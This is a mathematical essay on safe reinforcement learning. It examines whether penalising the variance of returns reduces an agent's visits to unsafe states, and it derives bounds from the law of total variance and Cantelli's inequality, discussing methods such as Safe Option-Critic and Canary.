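# Does lowering the variance of returns keep a reinforcement learning agent out of unsafe states? The formal guarantees and their assumptions

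## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The usual objective is to maximize the average reward over many runs. An agent can do well on that measure and still have some runs that end badly, which is a serious problem if it is flying a helicopter. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. One long-standing family of methods penalizes variability, so that the agent gives up some average reward in exchange for results that differ less from run to run.

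Some researchers also expect such a penalty to keep the agent out of dangerous states. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), for example, defines safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, in particular "reducing the visits to the undesirable states during the learning process". Its method limits the variance of the temporal-difference error, which the agent computes after every step to correct its estimates of future reward. The reasoning is roughly that a state's value is uncertain where this error varies a lot. Passing through such states makes the total reward vary, so an agent penalised for variance will learn to avoid them. This argument links variance to danger only by assuming that the states where the error varies a lot are also the undesirable ones.

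### Controllability

The idea comes from Gehring and Precup's *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (2013), which aimed to make exploration safer. They gave the agent a bonus for predictability, whereas many exploration methods give one for trying states the agent knows little about. They called a state controllable if the effects of actions there are easy to predict, and measured this as the negative of the average absolute temporal-difference error. Their agent picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ωC(s,a), where Q is the estimated future reward of action a in state s, C is the controllability and ω sets the amount of caution. (Elsewhere in this text C stands for a cost.) The bonus changes only the choice of actions, not the value estimates. They preferred the absolute error to the variance because outliers distort it less.

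Jain and colleagues kept the term "controllability" but redefined it as the negative of the *variance* of the error, and they used it in the training objective instead of in the choice of actions. Their agent works with options, which are sub-policies with their own rules for starting and stopping (such as "cross this room"). The objective is the expected return plus a weight times the controllability of the run's first state and option. The penalty applies only to that first pair, and they leave extending it to the rest of the run for future work.

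The 2018 formula also computes the error from the expected reward and an average over next states, which makes the error zero everywhere when the values are exact. The algorithm uses the error from the sampled step, which does vary, so the sampled error is presumably the intended one.

### A six-cell grid

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state, and a reward for each move. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state.

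In a grid of two rows and three columns, the agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and the cell between them is ice. Reaching the goal earns 50 and ends the run. Stepping onto the ice earns +15 or −15 with equal chance, and every other move earns 0. One policy, the direct route, goes right twice, over the ice. Another, the detour, goes up, right, right and down. The upper middle cell slopes, so an agent that tries to cross it slides onto the ice one time in ten and then walks to the goal.

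The return G is the sum of rewards in one run. Rewards are usually discounted, so a reward that arrives k steps after the first is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct route yields 45 from the goal plus or minus 15 from the ice, so G is 60 or 30. Its mean μ is 45 and its variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean, is 225. The detour yields 0.9³ × 50 = 36.45 in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, the ice adds or subtracts 0.9² × 15 = 12.15. The mean is still 36.45, and the variance is 0.1 × 12.15², or about 14.8.

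A variance-penalised objective is μ − λσ², where the designer chooses the weight λ. In this grid, the direct route scores higher at λ = 0 and the two routes tie at λ ≈ 0.041. Above that value the detour scores higher, which is the result that advocates of the penalty hope for.

The unsafe set U contains the states that the agent should never enter, here the single ice cell. For the claim to be meaningful, the designer must define U separately from the rewards. In the grid of Jain and colleagues, the "unsafe" cells are frozen ones whose rewards vary between −15 and 15 but have the same mean as everywhere else, so only their variability distinguishes them. Returns can also vary where there is no danger. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) defines a quantity for the largest return variance among policies that are already safe.

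Entries into U can be measured by visit probability or by visit count. The visit probability p is the probability that a run enters U at least once within the stated horizon. The visit count is the number of time steps that a run spends in U. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formalizes both, as a limit on the probability of any visit and a limit on the expected discounted number of visits. It also states that p is at most the mean visit count, which is true when the count is undiscounted. On the detour, p is 0.1, but the visit comes at the third step, so the mean discounted count is 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.073, which is less than p.

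Mean visit count and visit probability can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy enters U in a tenth of its runs and stays for ten steps each time, while another enters in half of its runs and leaves after one step. The second has half the mean visit count of the first (0.5 against 1) but five times the visit probability (0.5 against 0.1).

| Quantity | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
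| Mean return μ | 45 | 36.45 |
| Variance of the return σ² | 225 | 14.8 |
| Visit probability p | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean visit count | 1 | 0.1 |
| Return gap Δ | undefined | 0 |

The return gap Δ in the last row is the mean return of runs that avoid U minus the mean return of runs that enter it. It is undefined on the direct route because every run there enters the ice. It is zero on the detour because the runs that slide earn 36.45 on average, the same as the runs that don't. An agent that considers only the mean return therefore has no incentive to avoid the slide.

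Many safety methods represent danger as a cost separate from the reward. The cost return C is the sum of that cost over a run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes a limit on the expected value of C from a limit on the probability that C exceeds a threshold ℓ. The second is a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint, which requires that probability to be at most ε. If every step in U has cost 1 and every other step has cost 0, then C exceeds 0 exactly when the run has entered U, so the VaR constraint with ℓ = 0 is the same as p ≤ ε. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of C over the worst fraction ε of runs. On the detour, CVaR is 1 for ε = 0.05 and 0.5 for ε = 0.2.

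*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on p, although a suitable cost can make the expected-cost limit imply that the agent stays safe over the whole horizon with high probability. Because p is at most the mean visit count, keeping the mean count below ε also keeps p below ε. But a small p does not guarantee a small mean count. A policy that enters U in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for a hundred steps has a p of 0.01 and a mean count of 1.

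In their survey, Wachi and colleagues prove relations of this kind among seven common safety constraints. They list a limit on the variance of the return separately, among the formulations they did not integrate into their theory, and describe it as particularly useful in finance.

### From the temporal-difference error to the variance of the return

The temporal-difference error measures how much the agent's estimate of the return changes after one step. It is δ = R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state and action, minus the value of the previous pair. If the values are exact, δ averages to zero and varies only because of the randomness in that step.

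Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, prove how these errors add up. Write σ²(s,a) for the variance of the return after action a in state s. Then

σ²(s,a) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(s′,a′)],

and applying the formula to each later step in turn gives σ² = E[δ₀² + γ²δ₁² + γ⁴δ₂² + …]. The derivation takes two lines. The distance of the return from its mean equals δ plus γ times the same distance one step later, and when one squares this sum the cross term averages to zero. The formula holds for a given first state and action. If those vary as well, the spread of Q between them adds to σ². The objective in that paper averages σ²(s,a) over first states and actions, so it leaves this extra part out.

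On the detour, the first two errors are zero. The third is ±15 one time in ten, so its mean square is 22.5, which the weight 0.9⁴ reduces to the 14.8 found above. A penalty on the first error alone, as in *Safe Option-Critic*, would be zero on the detour and 225 on the direct route. This ranks the two routes correctly, but partly by luck, because with one more cell of plain floor before the ice, the first error would be zero on both. The journal version, *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), suggests that the first error might still pick up variation further along because the value estimates keep changing as new rewards come in. That could help during training, but not once the estimates have settled.

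### Randomness in the environment and ignorance about it

Outcomes can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is outcome randomness, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. The coin toss on the ice stays random however often the agent steps there. The second is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. An agent that has never tried the upper middle cell also does not know how often it will slide, but a thousand crossings would mostly settle that. According to Jain, Patil and colleagues, the theory of risk-sensitive Markov decision processes deals with outcome randomness, and the theory of robust Markov decision processes deals with model uncertainty. They place their own method in the risk-sensitive category.

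Outcome randomness and model uncertainty call for different proofs. For outcome randomness, one can treat the model as known, so each policy has a definite σ² and p, and a proof has to connect them. Proofs about model uncertainty usually start from data, which give a set of candidate models that contains the true environment with high probability. If it does, a policy that is safe in every candidate is safe in the true environment. Reducing model uncertainty helps directly because the agent may be uncertain about the danger itself.

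In practice, the line between randomness in the environment and the agent's incomplete learning is blurry. Gehring and Precup say that their measure reflects both, and that the part due to poorly learned values fades with learning. The abstract of the 2021 version of *Safe option-critic* refers to "model uncertainty", but the main text says that it addresses aleatoric uncertainty. The confusion persists in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adopts the variance-penalised objective but estimates the penalty from the spread of the agent's own value estimates, either over the course of learning or across ten parallel tables. That spread mostly reflects unfinished learning and, unlike the variance of the return, should shrink as the estimates settle.

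The journal version also changes the meaning of "safe". In it, Jain and colleagues count behaviour as safe if it avoids regions where the outcomes of actions are highly uncertain, which makes the claim close to true by definition. The claim does need a proof in its 2018 wording, where undesirable states exist independently of the penalty.

### Three claims of different strength

"Lower variance keeps the agent out of unsafe states" can mean at least three things.

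The weakest claim is the *bound claim*, that lower variance lowers an upper bound on p. Proving it requires an upper bound on p that grows with σ². The natural candidate is Cantelli's inequality, under which the probability that G falls at least t below its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). This bounds p only if a visit to U leaves the return at least some known amount t below its mean. That condition fails in the grid, where half of the runs that touch the ice end with returns above the mean. Even where the inequality applies, p can rise while the bound falls. For example, p can rise from 0.1 to 0.2 while the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

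The *comparison claim* is that, of two policies, the one with the lower variance σ² has the lower visit probability p. A proof has to show that σ² and p rank all the policies in some class in the same order, and a single pair in the wrong order refutes the claim for that class. The two routes in the grid are in the right order, but only because the reward on the ice depends on a coin toss. If the reward on the ice were always 0, both routes would have zero variance, and the agent would take the direct route over the ice every time, whatever the value of λ.

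Practitioners probably care most about the *learning claim*, that an algorithm that penalises variance ends up with a policy that visits unsafe states less often than the policy it would have learned at λ = 0. Proving this also requires showing that the algorithm converges, what it converges to, and that the quantity it penalises is the variance of the return. Convergence proofs can leave out the last condition. Those of Panda and colleagues, for example, require only that the estimated penalty stay bounded, whether or not it is accurate. The learning claim can still be true in a particular environment where the comparison claim fails for some other pair of policies, so an experiment can support it even where no general theorem exists.

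The learning claim also doesn't specify when the visits happen. The 2018 definition concerns visits during learning, which a theorem about the final policy does not cover. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the ice may have to cross it many times before it estimates the variance well enough to stay away.

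## Cases where variance and unsafe visits are tied by an exact formula

Proving the comparison claim requires knowing how σ² changes with p, which two exact formulas describe. The first is useful when entering U changes the average return, and the second when U differs from other states only in having noisier rewards. The derivations below are elementary and, except for the steps credited to a paper, do not come from the literature.

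### Splitting the variance by whether a run enters U

Suppose a fraction p of a policy's runs enter U. Let μ_U and V_U be the mean and variance of the return among these unsafe runs, and μ_S and V_S the same quantities among the remaining, safe runs. The return gap Δ is μ_S − μ_U. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means.

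The first part is pV_U + (1−p)V_S. For the second part, the overall mean is μ = pμ_U + (1−p)μ_S, so the unsafe runs average (1−p)Δ less than μ and the safe runs average pΔ more. Squaring these distances and weighting them by group size gives p(1−p)²Δ² + (1−p)p²Δ², which simplifies to p(1−p)Δ². Therefore

σ² = pV_U + (1−p)V_S + p(1−p)Δ².

On the detour in the six-cell grid, Δ and V_S are both zero, so only the first term remains. If instead every safe run returned 100 and every unsafe run returned 0, only the last term would remain. The variance would then be 475 at p = 0.05, 900 at p = 0.1, 2,500 at p = 0.5, and 900 again at p = 0.9.

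To isolate the effect of p, hold V_U, V_S and Δ fixed and differentiate:

dσ²/dp = V_U − V_S + (1−2p)Δ².

If V_U ≥ V_S and p is below one half, neither part is negative, so the variance rises with p. (The exception is when V_U = V_S and Δ = 0, where p has no effect on the variance at all.)

The sign of Δ doesn't matter, because Δ enters only as a square. This is probably the best argument for a variance penalty. Suppose unsafe runs earn 20 more than safe ones on average, perhaps because U is a shortcut. An agent that maximises mean return will seek U out. With V_U = V_S, p = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, a slight increase in p raises the mean return at a rate of 20 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.1 × 0.8 × 400 = 32, so the penalised agent is better off lowering p.

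The condition V_U ≥ V_S can easily fail. If a crash ends the run, the crashed runs may all have similar returns, while the safe runs last long enough for their returns to vary. With V_U = 0, V_S = 400 and Δ = 10, the variance falls from 369 at p = 0.1 to 301 at p = 0.3.

For two policies that share V_U, V_S and Δ, no calculus is needed. Subtracting one variance from the other gives

σ₂² − σ₁² = (p₂ − p₁)[V_U − V_S + (1 − p₁ − p₂)Δ²].

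The policy with the higher visit probability has the higher variance exactly when the bracket is positive. If V_U = V_S and Δ is not zero, the bracket is positive exactly when p₁ + p₂ < 1. Ranking by variance therefore gives the correct order for policies with p = 0.1 and p = 0.6, but not for policies with p = 0.3 and p = 0.8.

Two policies share V_U, V_S and Δ if they differ only in how likely an accident is, for example if they cross equally long bridges with different chances of slipping. Usually, though, the more careful policy is also slower, so discounting shrinks the returns of its safe runs. This changes Δ and often V_S.

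One return has the same V_U, V_S and Δ under every policy. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) study unsafe states that end the run, such as the explosion of a chemical plant, and define "risk" as the probability of reaching one. They attach an undiscounted cost of 1 to any run that does so. The cost return C is then 0 or 1, and they prove that its mean is p. Its variance is therefore p(1−p), so among policies with p at or below one half, the one with the lower variance of C always has the lower p. But a designer who can observe this cost doesn't need its variance, because the mean of C equals p at every value of p. Geibel and Wysotzki use the mean in their algorithm, which maximises a weighted return minus the risk and raises the weight on the return until the risk reaches a limit chosen by the user.

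### One variance, two ranges for the visit probability

V_U and V_S are rarely known, but they can't be negative. Dropping them from the formula leaves p(1−p)Δ² ≤ σ², or

p(1−p) ≤ σ²/Δ².

This inequality holds for each policy separately, even if policies differ in V_U, V_S or Δ. A lower bound on the size of Δ is enough. Unsafe runs need to have a shortfall only on average, whereas Cantelli's inequality needs a shortfall in every unsafe run.

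The product p(1−p) is zero at p = 0, peaks at one quarter when p = 0.5, and returns to zero at p = 1. A limit below one quarter therefore rules out a band of values in the middle and leaves a range on each side:

p ≤ ½(1 − √(1 − 4σ²/Δ²)) or p ≥ ½(1 + √(1 − 4σ²/Δ²)).

For Δ = 100 and σ = 30, the ratio σ²/Δ² is 0.09 and √(1 − 4σ²/Δ²) is 0.8, so p is at most 0.10 or at least 0.90. Other values of σ give the following limits.

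| Standard deviation σ, with Δ = 100 | p is at most | or p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.958 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50 or more | no limit | no limit |

The upper range contains policies that fail reliably. Geibel and Wysotzki report that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible. They conclude that a policy with a small variance can have a large risk.

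A lower limit on the mean return can rule out the upper range. Because μ = μ_S − pΔ, the visit probability is p = (μ_S − μ)/Δ. Suppose the designer knows that safe runs never average more than 150 and that Δ is at least 100, and requires a mean return of at least 95. Then p is at most (150 − 95)/100 = 0.55. On its own this is a weak guarantee, but it excludes everything above 0.90, so if σ is also 30, p must be at most 0.10. (A policy that enters U in every run has no Δ, so the designer also needs to know that such a policy would average less than 95.)

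This works only if unsafe runs earn less than safe ones. If they earn more, a high mean return is a reason to suspect unsafe visits. The variance also adds no information if μ_S and Δ are known exactly, since the mean return then determines p. It helps when the designer knows them only roughly, as in the example.

The variance-penalised objective includes the mean return but sets no lower limit on it, and with a heavy penalty the agent can end up in the upper range of p. Suppose again that safe runs return 100 and unsafe runs return 0, and that the only available policies have p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. With λ = 0.05, the first scores 50 − 0.05 × 2,500 = −75 and the second scores 10 − 0.05 × 900 = −35, so the agent picks the policy that enters U in nine runs out of ten. In general, if V_U = V_S and Δ is positive, the policy with the higher p scores higher when λΔ(p₁ + p₂ − 1) exceeds 1. This can't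 happen while λ is at most 1/Δ, so the risk comes from the larger penalties that a cautious designer might choose. A policy with p = 0 would score 100 here, more than either of these two.

### Unsafe states that differ only in their noise

When Δ = 0, the inequality above does not constrain p. This is the case in the grid experiments of Jain and colleagues, whose 2021 version gives the frozen cells normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The link between variance and visits there must come from V_U.

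Let t = 0, 1, 2, ... index the steps of a run. Suppose that every step in U adds noise to the reward, with mean zero and variance v, independently of everything else in the run. Suppose also that the policy would choose the same actions whatever the noise turned out to be. The path (the sequence of states and actions) then carries no information about the noise.

Now fix one path. Discounting multiplies the noise at step t by γᵗ and so multiplies its variance by γ^(2t). Because the noise terms are independent, their variances add up, and the total for the path is v times the sum of γ^(2t) over its unsafe steps. Let D be the average of that sum over all paths, and let W be the variance that the return would have without the noise. Applying the law of total variance again, this time with one group per path, gives

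σ² = vD + W.

There is no cross term because the noise averages to zero on every path. D is a discounted visit count that uses γ² instead of γ as the discount factor.

In the six-cell grid, W is zero on both routes because all runs on a route would have the same return without the noise. D is 1 on the direct route and 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066 on the detour, and multiplying D by v = 225 gives the variances found earlier.

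This formula is a special case of published results. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and Du, 2023) and the later *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* write the variance of an undiscounted return as the expected sum, over all steps, of the reward noise and the spread of future value across the possible next states. *RUDDER* (2018) gives a discounted version, which separates reward noise from the variation due to next states and actions. Setting the noise to v inside U and to zero elsewhere turns these into vD + W. The formula for temporal-difference errors also agrees, because if the noise does not influence the next state, the mean square of each error is the reward noise plus the spread of γQ(s′,a′).

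When rewards have no separate noise, W has two parts that matter for comparing policies, one from random transitions and one from random actions. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) derives them by applying the law of total variance at each step, first to the choice of action and then to the next state. The transition part is zero when transitions are deterministic. If the policy is also deterministic and every run starts in the same state, W is zero and σ² = vD. Every run then follows the same path, so p is either 0 or 1. A policy has zero variance if it avoids U and positive variance otherwise, so the policy with the lower variance never has the higher p. Zhou and colleagues point out that mazes and Atari games can often be modelled as deterministic, so this case can arise in practice.

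Even when W is unknown, the formula yields a bound on p. W can't be negative, so D ≤ σ²/v. If runs last at most T steps, every visit has a weight of at least γ^(2(T−1)), and p is at most the mean visit count. Hence

p ≤ σ²/(vγ^(2(T−1))).

With Jain and colleagues' noise and discount factor (v = 64 and γ = 0.99), runs of at most 50 steps, and σ² = 1, p is at most about 0.042. Unlike in the earlier case, p can't also be near 1, because every further visit adds noise, so a policy can't lower its variance by entering U more consistently.

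D and p can still rank policies differently, because D gives late visits little weight. At γ = 0.9, a visit at t = 10 has weight 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A policy that enters U for one step at t = 0 in 10% of its runs has D = 0.1. A policy that enters U for one step at t = 10 in 50% of its runs has D ≈ 0.06. If W is the same for both, the second policy has lower variance but five times the visit probability. An agent can therefore reduce the penalty by postponing its visits.

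### When the other variance moves the opposite way

For two policies that face the same noise, the difference in variance is

σ₂² − σ₁² = v(D₂ − D₁) + (W₂ − W₁).

A policy can therefore visit U more often and still have the lower variance, if its W is sufficiently lower. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that shows how easily this can happen. Their environment has two states, each equally likely at every step whatever the agent does. One policy earns 2 in the first state and 10 in the second, with no noise. The other earns 4 and 8 plus zero-mean noise, which they compare to investing in a risky stock. Both average 6 per step.

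Over T undiscounted steps, the variance of the first policy's return is 16T, all of it from switching between states. The second policy's variance is 4T from switching plus vT from noise, which is lower than the first's whenever v is below 12. A variance penalty would then favour the second policy, which makes a risky investment at every step, over the first, which makes none. If risky investments count as unsafe steps, the penalty would therefore favour the less safe policy. The first policy's total return is always at least 2T, while the second's has no guaranteed minimum if its noise is unbounded.

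Vadori and colleagues respond by penalising only the part of the reward that the agent could not predict when it chose its action. The variance of this part is a sum of one-step reward variances, each weighted by γ^(2t). If rewards outside U are predictable, the sum is exactly vD, and W no longer matters. However, the agent no longer tries to avoid other kinds of variation, and the method can't detect an unsafe state whose rewards are predictable.

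Another option is to keep the full variance and limit W. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* proves such a limit for safe policies, defined there as those that take only permitted actions and never risk reaching a state without a permitted way to continue. For these policies, the variance due to random transitions is at most S²B/4, where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path and S is the largest difference in expected future reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Suppose a safe policy has noiseless rewards, B = 4 and S = 0.2, so its variance is at most 0.04. If every step in U gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then v = 0.25, and any policy with a mean visit count above 0.16 must have a higher variance than the safe one. Policies with a lower count could still have a lower variance than the safe one.

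W doesn't always conflict with safety. The same paper illustrates this with three environments that have identical rewards and transitions and differ only in which actions are forbidden. In one, the ban removes the only random branch and therefore all the variance from transitions.

These results assume that the policy does not react to the noise. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example where it does. The agent can take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, then choose between a sure 0 and a sure 1. If it takes the sure 1 after losing and the sure 0 after winning, the total is always 1 and the variance is zero. If the gamble takes place in U, this policy enters U in every run, and vD is 0.25 even though the variance is zero. The later reward cancels the noise, so the variances no longer add.

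Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that no policy that depends only on the current state and time can achieve this, because its second reward is uncorrelated with the first. But an agent that observes a running score or remembers past rewards could learn to do it. The noise also must not affect the next state, because the agent could then react to the noise indirectly.

### Conditions for the comparison claim

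When policies have the same V_U, V_S and Δ, the comparison claim holds if V_U ≥ V_S, every p is below one half, and either Δ is nonzero or V_U is strictly larger than V_S. In practice these values will rarely match exactly, but they don't have to if the difference in variance is large enough. Suppose the within-group part, pV_U + (1−p)V_S, lies between 0 and 200 for every policy, and Δ is always 100. If one policy has a variance of 900 and another has 600, the within-group parts can account for at most 200 of the difference of 300. The second policy must therefore have the smaller p(1−p) and, since both probabilities are below one half, the smaller p. A difference of 100 would not be enough, because a policy with p = 0.076 and a within-group part of 200 has a variance of about 900, while one with p = 0.088 and a within-group part of 0 has a variance of about 800.

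For unsafe states marked only by noise, p can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The noise must have mean zero, the same variance v throughout U, and no influence on later states or actions. The difference in variance must also be larger than any difference in W could explain, so that the policy with the lower variance has the lower D. D equals pw, where w is the sum of the weights γ^(2t) over a run's unsafe steps, averaged over the runs that enter U. If w is the same for both policies, for instance because each unsafe run makes a single visit at the same step, a lower D means a lower p. If w differs, the comparison claim still holds for the discounted visit count D but can fail for the visit probability p.

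## Bounds on unsafe visits from variance and from other risk measures

To rank policies with the formulas in the previous section, a designer must know a good deal about the policies, such as how much the returns of their safe runs vary. Tail bounds require less information. A tail bound limits the probability that a random quantity, such as the cost return C, reaches a high value. If C reaches that value in every run that enters U, the same limit applies to p. However, the bound does not determine how far p lies below that limit.

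Below, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of C, and μ_G and σ_G² are those of the reward return G.

### Cantelli's inequality

The standard proof assumes that every run that enters U has a cost return above some limit ℓ. Call this the separation assumption. It makes p at most P(C ≥ ℓ), and if μ is below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality then gives

p ≤ P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

To derive the inequality, let t = ℓ − μ and take any a ≥ 0. In a run with C ≥ ℓ, the ratio (C − μ + a)²/(t + a)² is at least 1, and in every other run it is at least 0. Its average is therefore at least P(C ≥ ℓ). That average equals (σ² + a²)/(t + a)². It is smallest at a = σ²/t, where it equals σ²/(σ² + t²).

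Suppose μ = 5 and ℓ = 25. With σ = 10, the bound is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.20. With σ = 5, it is 25/(25 + 400) ≈ 0.059, so halving the standard deviation cuts the bound by more than two thirds. But if the change that halves σ also raises μ to 17, the bound becomes 25/(25 + 64) ≈ 0.28, which is higher than the original 0.20.

The bound, 1/(1 + k²), depends only on k = (ℓ − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the limit. Using it to prove p ≤ 0.1 requires k ≥ 3, and p ≤ 0.02 requires k ≥ 7.

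No better bound can be derived from μ and σ² alone, because some distribution always attains this one. For μ = 5 and σ = 10, let C be 0 in 80% of runs and 25 in the other 20%. Then C has the required mean and standard deviation, and it reaches the limit in exactly 20% of runs.

Most distributions stay far below the bound. If C is normally distributed with the same μ and σ, it reaches 25 in only about 2.3% of runs. Reducing the bound therefore doesn't guarantee a lower probability of reaching the limit. A second policy might have a cost of 25 in 5.9% of runs and 3.75 in the rest. Its mean is again 5, but its standard deviation is 5, half that of the first policy. Its bound is 0.059 instead of 0.20, yet it reaches the limit more than twice as often.

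The separation assumption is easy to satisfy when the designer chooses the costs. It holds if costs are never negative, the sum is undiscounted and entering U has a cost above ℓ. Discounting can break it. If entering U has a cost of 30 and the discount factor is 0.99, an entry at step 19 or later adds less than 25 to C. Negative costs can also break it by offsetting the cost of an entry. The assumption allows safe runs to exceed ℓ too, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

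For the return G, the assumption is that every unsafe run has a return at or below some threshold that is less than the mean. This is harder to arrange because the rewards also have to describe the task.

### What a variance-penalised score guarantees

Cantelli's inequality also yields a guarantee for the variance-penalised objective itself. Suppose a policy scores J = μ_G − λσ_G², with λ > 0, and every run that enters U returns at most g, where g is less than J. Then

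p ≤ 1/(1 + 4λ(J − g)).

The proof starts from the mean return, J + λσ_G². Unsafe runs fall short of it by at least t = (J − g) + λσ_G². The square of a sum of two non-negative numbers is at least four times their product, so t² ≥ 4λ(J − g)σ_G². Substituting this bound into Cantelli's inequality gives the result.

If unsafe runs return at most 0 and a policy scores 60 at λ = 0.1, then the probability p of an unsafe run is at most 0.04. The designer can compute this bound without knowing the mean and variance separately.

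A larger λ doesn't always improve the guarantee, because it also lowers the score. In the earlier example with λ = 0.05, both policies scored below 0, which is the return of an unsafe run, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

The same argument works for costs. A constraint μ + λσ² ≤ b, with b below ℓ, implies P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ 1/(1 + 4λ(ℓ − b)). *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) treats constraints of this kind together with limits on CVaR and on P(C ≥ ℓ). It writes each constrained quantity as the minimum, over an extra number η, of the average of some function f(C, η) plus a term that depends only on η. For the mean-variance constraint, f is (1 − 2λη)C + λC² and the extra term is λη², so the minimum is μ + λσ², reached at η = μ. One training algorithm can then handle all of these constraints, but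 the paper's convergence proof for limits on expected cost doesn't generally extend to them.

### Training under a Cantelli constraint

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds Cantelli's inequality into a training method called Canary. The method is designed to maximise reward subject to the VaR constraint q ≤ ε, where q = P(C > ℓ) is the violation probability. Under the separation assumption, p is at most q.

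Canary requires the Cantelli bound to be at most ε. Rearranged, this is

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0, together with μ ≤ ℓ.

The condition on the mean is necessary because B contains the square of μ − ℓ, so the sign of the difference is lost. For ε = 0.02, ℓ = 25 and σ = 5, a policy with μ = 60 also has B = 0, since 49 × 25 = 35², even though its mean is seven standard deviations on the wrong side of the limit.

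The two conditions are equivalent to μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ. The left side is the largest CVaR that any distribution with mean μ and variance σ² can have, so every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint. CVaR is never below VaR, so every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the VaR constraint.

The reverse doesn't hold. With ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 25, a cost that is 5 in 96% of runs and 45 in 4% satisfies the VaR constraint, but its average over the worst 5% of runs is 37, so it fails the CVaR constraint. A cost that is 0 or 20 with equal chance never exceeds 25, so it satisfies both. But its mean and standard deviation are both 10, and 10 + 10√19 is about 54, which is above 25, so it fails the Cantelli constraint.

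#### Turning the variance into per-step costs

Canary extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps and predicts the effect of each step from runs of the current policy. The prediction works only for averages of sums of per-step costs, which include the mean of C but not its variance.

Tangri and Calliess solve this by tracking the total cost so far. If that total is y and the next step adds x, its square grows by 2yx + x². They treat this growth as an extra cost at each step, so the extra costs sum to C², where C is the total cost of the run. For example, costs of 2 and then 3 give extra costs of 4 and 21, which sum to 5². Computing the extra cost requires y and the current discount factor, so they add both to the state. The variance is the mean of C² minus μ², where μ is the mean of C. They approximate μ² separately because it depends on pairs of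 runs and no per-step cost can represent it.

This running total is the kind of memory that let the agent in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's gambling example cancel its own noise. It doesn't invalidate the bound here, because Cantelli's inequality holds however the policy achieves its low variance.

#### Guarantees during training

The predictions are approximate, so an update that should satisfy the constraints may break them. Theorem 4.1 limits by how much. After a regular update, the new policy satisfies

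μ ≤ ℓ + Kα and B ≤ K[(1/ε − 1)α₂ + 2|ℓ|α + 2αM/ε], where K = √(2κ) γ_c/(1 − γ_c)².

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and κ limits how far one update can move the policy. The number α is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost under the old policy, and α₂ is the same quantity for the squared cost. M is the absolute value of the old policy's mean cost, plus α/(1 − γ_c).

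With κ = 0.01, the value Tangri and Calliess use, K is about 13 at γ_c = 0.9 and about 1,400 at γ_c = 0.99. K grows without limit as γ_c approaches 1, the value their experiments use, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those experiments. The theorem also assumes bounded costs and ignores errors in estimating means and advantages from a finite number of runs, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge.

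Sometimes no small step satisfies both constraints. If the mean is the obstacle, Canary takes the step that lowers the mean cost most. If only B is the obstacle, it lowers B as far as possible while keeping the predicted mean within the limit. Neither the recovery steps nor the regular updates guarantee q ≤ ε.

#### When the mean cost exceeds the limit

Corollary 4.2 identifies policies that certainly violate the VaR constraint. Applying Cantelli's inequality to −C gives, for μ above ℓ,

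q ≥ (μ − ℓ)²/(σ² + (μ − ℓ)²).

This lower bound exceeds ε, making a violation certain, when μ is greater than ℓ + σ/√(1/ε − 1). After a regular update, or a recovery step that lowers B, the corollary rules this case out if σ is at least √(1/ε − 1) Kα, so it is a *large* standard deviation that keeps the policy out of this region.

With ℓ = 25 and μ = 30, the formula gives a q of at least 0.20 for σ = 10, at least 0.50 for σ = 5 and at least 0.96 for σ = 1. Lower variance makes violation more certain because fewer runs deviate far enough from the mean to end up below the limit. Frequent violations imply frequent visits to U only if safe runs have costs of at most ℓ, which the separation assumption doesn't require.

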